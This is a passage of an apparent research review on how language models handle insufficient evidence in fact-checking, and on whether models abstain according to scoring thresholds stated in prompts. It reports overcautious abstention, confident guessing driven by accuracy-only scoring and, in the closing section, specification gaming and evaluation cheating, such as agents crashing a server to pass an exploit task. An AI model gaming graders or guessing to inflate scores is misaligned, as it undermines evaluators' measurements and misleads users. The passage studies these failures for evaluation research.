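| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The model trained on blank evidence failed even on unrelated passages, so it hadn't learned to detect when a passage was off topic, let alone when relevant evidence was incomplete. Two other small classifiers, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also scored 1.000 on blank evidence and 0.000 on the near-miss and cited passages. This happened in all five training runs of each model.

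The score of 0.947 on position-biased evidence suggests that DeBERTa's rule for answering "not enough information" covered more than blank evidence. Based on the published averages, the position-biased passages are about 22 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The unrelated, near-miss and cited passages average over 180, and the evidence for supported and refuted claims about 265. A rule of answering "not enough information" whenever there is very little text would produce the pattern in the table.

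Another test supports this explanation. It used 114 insufficient passages, averaging 24 tokens, from the same documents as the decisive evidence. After training only on blank evidence, DeBERTa got 89.8% of them right, RoBERTa about half and SciBERT none. The three similar models apparently learned different rules from the same training examples, and all of these rules gave perfect scores on blank evidence.

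### The human-checked cases

A passage that shares many words with a claim may support or refute it, so two annotators checked whether the evidence was really insufficient in 250 near-miss and cited examples. They agreed 94.8% of the time. After discussing their disagreements, they rejected 10.8% of the examples because the evidence was sufficient. Without this check, a benchmark built this way would mark some correct verdicts as wrong.

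Of the 223 valid examples, 195 were hard, meaning related to the claim and not simply off topic, and 54 of those were in the part of the data kept for testing. DeBERTa's answers on these were as follows:

| Trained on | "Not enough information" (correct) | "Supported" | "Refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Unrelated | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
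| Blank | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-biased | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

With blank training, the model recognized none of the 54, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its recall at 6.6%. A company that tested this verifier only on blank evidence would have seen a perfect score, but the verifier would then have labeled most claims with relevant but incomplete evidence as "supported".

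Qiu and colleagues suggest that such models answer "supported" because the claim and the evidence share words. This may be part of the explanation, but SciFact also has nearly twice as many supported claims as refuted ones, which could favor "supported" when a model never answers "not enough information" and has to choose one of the other verdicts. SciBERT, after the same training, split its errors much more evenly, with 57.4% "supported" and 42.6% "refuted".

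HoVer is a benchmark whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles. When one needed fact was missing, a model trained on blank evidence answered "supported" for 43.1% of the claims and never answered "not enough information". It must have answered "refuted" for the remaining 57%, although the evidence was still related to the claim.

On the 54 cases, DeBERTa gave "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3%, "supported" 54.0% and "refuted" 44.8%. It was confident in ruling out "not enough information" but close to undecided between the other two verdicts, so the paper is only partly right to call the failure high-confidence misclassification.

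The better recalls in the table may also be misleading, because all 54 cases have the same correct answer and a model can score well by overusing it. On the cited test, the model trained on cited evidence had an average F1 of only about 0.29 on supported and refuted claims, calculated from its macro-F1. Its 67.9% recall is therefore only a weak sign that it can tell sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence.

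### Mixed training and a larger model

Training on several kinds of evidence helped, but how much depended on the mixture. DeBERTa's recall on the human-checked cases was only 17.8% after training on blank, unrelated and position-biased examples, 77.0% after training on near-miss and cited examples, and 91.5% after training on all five kinds. The model trained on all five still had an F1 of about 0.90 on the easy kinds and 0.80 on the hard ones, so its overall score would depend on the mix of kinds in the test.

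Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older open-weight language model, did much better to begin with. Qiu and colleagues tested it before any extra training and after fine-tuning on 831 examples, 294 of which had insufficient evidence. Each mixture had the same number of examples and the same supported and refuted claims.

| Qwen2.5-7B | F1, blank evidence | F1, near-miss and cited | Recall, human-checked cases |
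|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuned on blank | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned on near-miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuned on all five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% |

Fine-tuning on blank evidence made the model perfect on the matching test but almost useless on the hard cases, so a developer who checked only the matching test score would have seen an improvement.

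Part of the original model's 96.3% came from answering "not enough information" too often. On the main tests, it gave this verdict 45.3% of the time, when 34.5% would have been correct. After fine-tuning on all five kinds, it did so 34.3% of the time. Recall on the hard cases also fell, but the F1 on refuted claims rose from 0.532 to 0.795, so the model had become better at distinguishing the verdicts.

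Qiu and colleagues also gave the original Qwen model the claims with no evidence or with evidence shuffled between claims. It nearly always answered "not enough information", so unlike the early FEVER classifiers, it was not predicting the verdict from the claim's wording.

A paired test, similar to the one in CROWN-QA, presented each of 114 claims once with decisive evidence and once with an insufficient passage. The original Qwen model got both versions right for 53.5% of the claims. This fell to 12.6% after fine-tuning on blank evidence and rose to about 65% after fine-tuning on either mixture. Nobody has shown that blank evidence causes the same decline in larger or newer language models. Llama 3.1 8B was a candidate for the same experiment, but its answers depended too much on the order of the verdicts in the prompt.

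### A written rule against treating silence as refutation

The prompt can also set the rule a language model uses to judge claims. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), three models wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, including about a million by GPT-5-mini. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then compared claims from samples of the articles with Wikipedia or pages from selected websites.

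The judge's prompt states the open-world rule in strong terms and allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. It includes three worked examples, one of them close to the Paris school case.

Saeed and Razniewski added the rule because they expected a judge without it to treat missing evidence as refutation and overcount false claims. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects with a Wikipedia page, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If a judge without the rule had marked one in ten of the insufficient claims as refuted, the refuted share would have risen to about 4.3%.

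However, they did not measure how much the rule helped, because they used the same prompt for every result they report. The closest evidence comes from a program that changed "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" when their explanations contained phrases such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the judge's "refuted" verdicts. The judge therefore sometimes broke the rule even though it was in the prompt, and the program could catch only the violations whose explanations contained such phrases.

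A human annotator also reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" verdicts, 87.9% of the "supported" ones and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on refutations to the difficulty of telling a contradiction from an omission. The published numbers are inconsistent, however. Agreement of 81.8% means that the annotator accepted 27 of the 33 refutations, but the paper gives the annotator's total for "refuted" as 24.

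They argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, but this holds only for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the real results, "insufficient" is about 25 times as common as "refuted". If just one of the 33 sampled "insufficient" verdicts should have been "refuted", and the same proportion held for all "insufficient" verdicts, the share of false claims would nearly double.

The rule also affects what "1.2% false" means. Suppose GPT-5-mini had written that the engineer Vannevar Bush won a Nobel Prize. His Wikipedia article would be unlikely to say that he didn't, so the judge would have to answer "insufficient", even though a long biography that mentions no Nobel Prize is good evidence that he never won one. A locally closed rule could count the claim as refuted. Under the open-world rule, many invented facts will be counted as unverifiable, so the low refutation rate only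 weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the model's main problem is a lack of evidence rather than false statements.

### Verdicts changed after the model has answered

In some systems, a "not enough information" verdict can come from validation rules rather than the model. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims through a complete fact-checking system, from search to final verdict. Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, judged the claims. Validation rules then checked its reply and, if the verdict failed, changed it to "not enough information".

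One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting evidence, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. The validation program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". In a confusion matrix, this error would look like excessive caution.

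The main test used small collections made from the annotators' own evidence, so the evidence was easy to find. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the answer key lists as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the model had received all the evidence the key requires. The model chose the verdict itself in 15 of these cases, and the validation rules imposed it in the other 18.

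Eight of the 18 came from a rule for claims about what someone said. When a claim contained words like "declared" or "according to", the program prompted the model to check whether the evidence established the speaker, the statement and the time. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered the rule because the program treated "states" as a verb. Across all the claims, the rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

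The validation rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 on the 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Pavlíček and colleagues compared the verdicts before and after validation in the same run, so chance differences between runs can't explain this loss.

The model's own 15 abstentions are harder to classify. In one case, the claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the evidence described it as a science-fiction film. The annotators marked the claim refuted, which makes sense only if the description names every genre the film belongs to. Abstaining doesn't require that assumption, so the model's answer fits the open-world rule better than the annotators' label does.

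In four other cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as refutation, while the model answered that the evidence did not cover the event itself. Pavlíček and colleagues used another language model to categorize these cases, and they present the categories as exploratory.

Ten judges from eight model families also received the same evidence, with an earlier prompt and without the rule about reported statements. Of the 215 claims that the key lists as supported or refuted, the number that ended as "not enough information" ranged from 17 for Qwen 3.5 9B to 82 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. The judges produced most of these verdicts themselves, and validation imposed only 85 of the 476 across all ten judges.

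The effect of the validation rules also depended on the model. The rules added four correct verdicts for Qwen 3.5 9B but removed 15 for Muse Glimmer 30B, mainly because Muse Glimmer often called a claim supported but also reported that the evidence covered too little of it. Nobody checked whether the evidence in this comparison was sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

### When the evidence is merely related

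The same study found the opposite problem when the system searched all of Wikipedia. In the small collections, 39 of the 65 claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information" had no evidence on their subject. The system got all but one of these right. The other 26 had sentences that annotators had chosen for a related claim, and the system got 15 of those wrong.

A search of about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages found related text for many more claims. The table shows how many verdicts were correct with each source.

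| Claims | Small collections | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy was on claims with insufficient evidence. In a further test on 714 claims not used to develop the system, it recognized only 13 of 72 insufficient-evidence claims from FEVER and 54 of 166 from FEVER 2.0.

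This resembles the NEI-CAP result, but some of the new passages may settle claims that the annotators thought were open. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the extra "supported" and "refuted" verdicts had good evidence behind them. The system disagreed with the answer key much more often, but the figures don't show how often the key was right.

### Results for each AVeriTeC verdict

A breakdown of results by verdict can measure recall on missing evidence only if the answer key includes a verdict for it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models could also answer "Not Enough Information", but this was not the correct answer for any claim, so the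 macro-F1 scores exclude it.

AVeriTeC does include it, along with a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. The counts below are calculated from Pavlíček and colleagues' results for Qwen 3.5 9B. The first two columns of results use a single search, and in the last column the model chose its own searches.

| Correct verdict | Claims | Annotators' evidence | Archived web pages | Archived web pages, own searches |
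|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 66 | 42 | 20 | 23 |
| Supported | 21 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Not enough information | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicting evidence | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total correct | 100 | 65 | 36 | 42 |

A system that always answered "refuted" would score 66, more than any of these. With the annotators' evidence, the tested system's recall on "not enough information" was six out of seven, but it gave that verdict 30 times. Of those 30 claims, 19 were refuted, four were supported and one had conflicting evidence. Its precision on the verdict was therefore only 20%, partly because of the validation rules.

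With archived web pages, letting the model choose its own searches instead of using a single search raised the number of correct verdicts from 36 to 42. Four of the six extra correct verdicts were on claims with insufficient evidence, but the agent returned all the pages cited by the annotators for fewer claims than the single search did. This gain could be due to more caution just as plausibly as to better searching.

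The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. At 95% confidence, six correct out of seven is compatible with a true recall of about 42% or more, and one out of seven with a true recall of about 58% or less. But other systems have had trouble with these verdicts too. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

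## Scoring rules stated in the prompt

An instructed rule can also govern whether to answer at all. Some prompts state the penalty for a wrong answer and let the model decide when "I don't know" is the better reply. If a prompt states no penalty, the obvious implicit rule is "always guess", because a model loses nothing by guessing if the benchmark only counts correct answers.

### When answering pays

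Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering gives a higher expected score only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t.

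With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The question can therefore distinguish a model that follows the scoring rule from one that always guesses, since the latter answers under both thresholds.

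Researchers write the rule in several equivalent ways:

| Version | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining, minus t | 1 − t | 0 | −t |

Dividing the bottom row by 1 − t gives the top row. The best decisions are the same under all three versions, but the scores are on different scales. Scores below use the penalty version unless otherwise stated.

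The average score on a test is the share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t)/(1 − t). A model therefore outscores one that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t.

A model can follow the rule and still get a negative score if it overestimates its accuracy. For example, if it estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%, it will answer at t = 0.75 and lose points on average.

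### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy is the case where t = 0. A wrong answer loses no points, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) used this to explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently, comparing them to students who guess on a hard exam. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gave a short proof that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Whatever the test-taker believes, at least one of the possible answers has some chance of being correct.

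They argue more broadly that developers choose models by headline accuracy and so end up favouring models that guess. Of the ten influential evaluations they examined, only WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests, offered even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with factual errors. The proof about scoring is solid, but the claim about developers is harder to establish because the study did not train models under different scoring systems and compare them.

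A per-outcome breakdown shows what accuracy leaves out. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally answer as many questions as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the 2025 paper, gives this split for two of the company's models:

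| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −51 per 100 questions, and the newer model would score −4. Neither model was told of a penalty, so these scores measure how useful their default behavior would be under that rule, not whether they can follow it.

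Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, testing two models with and without an instruction never to abstain. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, so it evidently could follow the instruction.

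The extra answers also suggest that GPT-5-mini had abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It had been right on 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. The share of the test it answered then rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If its original answers mostly stayed the same, about one in ten of the extra answers was correct.

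### Frontier models under stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule alongside each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, as the rule requires.

The table gives average scores per question with a penalty of 1 point for errors. For the last column, the model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent.

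| Model | No rule stated | Threshold of 0.5 stated | Threshold stated, answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the threshold helped every model. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero unless they compared answers first, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The models did abstain more as the stakes rose, so "always guess" describes them poorly. They may have overestimated their chances of being right or adjusted too little to the threshold, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

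The choice of score affects which methods look good. Comparing answers lowered the accuracy of all four models when the prompt stated no rule, including Gemini's from 71% to 61%, because it removed some correct answers. When the prompt stated a threshold, comparing answers improved every model's score at every threshold.

Models barely responded to much higher penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). The study covered 11 models that were at or near the frontier at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed abstention and included an instruction to maximize the expected score.

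The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 1, this could be reasonable, since a model that is usually right should usually answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 100/101, or about 99%, confident. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question. Abstention rates stayed nearly flat up to this penalty, which fits "always guess" much better than the stated rule.

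Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. This is too strong as a general claim, because the four models in the SimpleQA study did respond to their prompts. Those prompts stated the threshold, so the models didn't have to work it out from a penalty. But that probably isn't the main reason for the different results, since Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test with penalties and got similar results. The type of question may matter more. A model that has just worked through a mathematics problem may be surer of its answer than one trying to recall an obscure date. Nobody has tested this by running both sets of questions on the same models.

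Earlier studies also found mixed results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not often enough to maximize their scores. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. In a third study, RiskEval, abstention barely changed with the penalty.

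### Wording and threshold in smaller models

Moon's own experiments, published in November 2026, separate the effect of the threshold from that of the wording around it. They cover 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), three from each of four open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. They use short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets.

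The basic prompt used the wording from the SimpleQA study, which tells the model to abstain below a given probability and states how much credit abstaining earns. Another version added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained, in per cent, including three larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Line added, no rule | Line added, t = 0.5 | Line added, t = 0.9 |
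|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

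With the line added, the models did abstain more when the prompt stated a rule, averaging 93% with a threshold of 0.5 and 54% with no rule. They seem to have responded to the implication that abstaining was sometimes appropriate, but not to the value of the threshold.

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. But four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line added, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

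The line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply, so its effect could come from either. Other wordings at t = 0.75 suggest that naming a way to abstain matters more. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention from the basic prompt's 20% to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold stated, raised it to 55%. The penalty wording from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, with the penalty corrected from 2 points to 3, produced 24% abstention. The correction was needed because a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%, not 75%.

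Tulu 3 shows how much an apparent implicit rule can depend on the prompt. At the thresholds tested without the line, "always guess" predicts at least 92% of the model's decisions. With the line, "always abstain" predicts 76% to 82% of them, although the line doesn't change the scoring. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could easily call the model reckless or overcautious.

The scores also don't show whether a model follows the threshold. With the basic prompt and t = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored between −1.08 and −0.23, worse than always abstaining. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33, yet it abstained slightly less at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Its positive score shows that it was usually right when it answered, but not that it was using the threshold in the prompt.

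### Declining at 0.5 and answering at 0.9

Suppose a model declines a question when the threshold is 0.5 but answers it when the threshold is 0.9. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right fits both decisions, because following the rule would require an estimate of at most 0.5 in the first case and above 0.9 in the second.

Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. With the basic prompt, they occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the model's estimate, but it assumes that the estimate stays the same across thresholds. That assumption could fail if a higher threshold in the prompt changes the model's confidence.

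The result also depends on what counts as abstaining. The main grader, a language model, counted any reply that in substance gave no answer. Under a stricter definition, which required the first sentence to contain a phrase such as "I don't know", the share of reversals was 32.2% to 53.7% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for the other nine. The other nine rarely declared an abstention in the first sentence, and a model that always answers can't reverse a decision, so their low shares don't show that they followed the threshold well.

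A model that always abstains also passes the check. With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions because the models declined nearly all of them. A model with very low confidence could even be following the stated rule by doing this. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint's decisions imply that it put its chance of being right below 50% on 483 of 500 questions, and when it had to answer those, it was right 32% of the time. But that average can include many questions the model is very likely to get right, and a better estimate would have identified some of them.

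### Giving the model its chance of being right

A model may fail to follow the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right or because it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. To tell these causes apart, Moon gave the models the probability. The prompt showed a question, the model's own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". Moon then stated the scoring rule and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9.

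Moon scored models by how much their probability of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is the average drop at stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, where the correct decision changes, minus the average drop on control questions at 20%, 40% and 95%, where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

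The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Poor self-knowledge alone can't easily explain this, because the prompt stated the probability. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, however, the models' own judgement of the answer influenced the decision about as much as the stated probability did, so they may not have used that probability as their estimate. OLMo 3 relied mainly on the stated probability, so it is a clearer case of failing to apply the threshold.

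When the prompt left out the question and the answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. The rule seems easier for some models to apply when the prompt contains no actual answer. This fits the study by Wu and colleagues, in which models decided better when they considered the choice separately from the question.

Some larger models did better even with the question present. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, both models' abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a supplied probability won't necessarily apply it to its own answers.

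### Multiple-choice questions with no correct option

Another way to control a model's chance of being right is to remove the correct answer from a multiple-choice question. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with 1,118 mathematics questions. Choosing any of the remaining options lost points, while abstaining scored 0. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose an invalid option, counting only those it had consistently answered correctly when the right option was there.

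| Model | Loses 0.5 | Loses 1 | Loses 2 | Loses 1, no explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 21.7 |

For the first three columns, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid. For the last column, the prompt gave the scoring rules without this instruction. As in Moon's experiments, the instruction had a large effect and the size of the penalty had almost no effect.

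The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence here, though. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, so answering is worthwhile above a confidence of only 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. Under all three penalties, a model should abstain if it notices that the right option is missing, and answer if it is convinced that a wrong option is right. The errors therefore show that models often fail to reject a bad set of options, but they are little evidence of whether models take the penalty into account.

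Newer and larger models also made these errors. With a penalty of 1 point and the explicit instruction, GPT-5 chose an invalid option on 10.2% of the questions it had consistently solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4%.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have a program, instead of the model, decide which answers to show. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and is then asked in a new chat whether its answer is correct. A formula fitted to questions with known answers converts the model's probability of replying "true" into an estimated chance that the answer is right. The program shows the answer only if this estimate is above the threshold, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers shown.

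The table compares this with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Answered with the line | Accuracy on those | Answered with external threshold | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 0.5, the external threshold was clearly better because it let through many more answers that were worth giving. At 0.75, the score difference was too small to be sure of. At 0.9, where abstentions earned 0.9 points, both methods scored within 0.01 points per question of always abstaining.

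These results depend on fitting the formula on suitable questions. Each estimate came from other questions in the same test, which a developer wouldn't normally have. When Moon fitted the formula on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program released 29% of the answers and did worse than always abstaining. When it was fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. The guarantee that higher thresholds never release more answers held in both cases, so it doesn't ensure that the released answers are good enough.

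Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge answers from Qwen3-14B. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector released 30.9% of TriviaQA answers on average, compared with 20.2% for a method much like Moon's. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another question set, the selector again scored higher than the simpler method but lower than always abstaining.

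Exact-match grading caused part of the shortfall on NQ-Open. A partial review found 19 replies that the grader had marked wrong even though they meant the same as a correct answer. Correcting the grades of the reviewed replies raised the score, but it remained negative.

### Training models to follow the threshold

Training can teach a model to abstain, but teaching one model to adjust its abstention to the prompt is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from near zero to 34.39%. When they instead trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points over the same range. Each separate copy had learned one level of caution rather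 than how to follow a stated rule, so a developer would have to pick the right copy for each penalty.

The way training compares rewards may be part of the problem. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by sampling several replies to a question and comparing each reply's reward with the average of the others. Under their scoring, a correct answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65 at a threshold of 0.65. At 0.85, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is 1 point in both cases, so if every sampled reply is an answer, the comparison gives the same result at either threshold. The model can learn directly from the threshold only when some of the replies are abstentions.

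None of the changes to this training produced a reliable gain. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by 2.03 percentage points in the model whose rewards used the stated threshold, and by 2.23 points in a control model whose rewards always used 0.75. There is therefore no sign that matching the reward to the prompt made the model respond more to the threshold.

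Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But this behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions answered rose to 93%.

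## Whether this is specification gaming

Whether a model is gaming the benchmark depends on the definition of specification gaming and on what the scorer rewards. This applies both to a model that guesses whenever it is unsure, which seems to be trying to raise its score, and to one that answers "unknown" about a complete record, which just seems to be wrong.

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They also admit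 that there is no objective way to separate such exploits from welcome surprises, such as the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses the related term "evaluation cheating". In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman apply it when a model takes advantage of a mismatch between what a task should measure and how evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In one of CAISI's internal tests, agents are supposed to exploit known software vulnerabilities, but in at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by crashing the server instead.

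Neither definition requires the model to know that it is doing anything wrong. In a longer write-up, NIST explains that CAISI goes by the evaluator's intent and doesn't try to determine whether the model understood that intent, or should have. The model doesn't have to break an explicit rule in the prompt either. An unintended solution still spoils the measurement and puts models that follow the intent of the instructions at a disadvantage.

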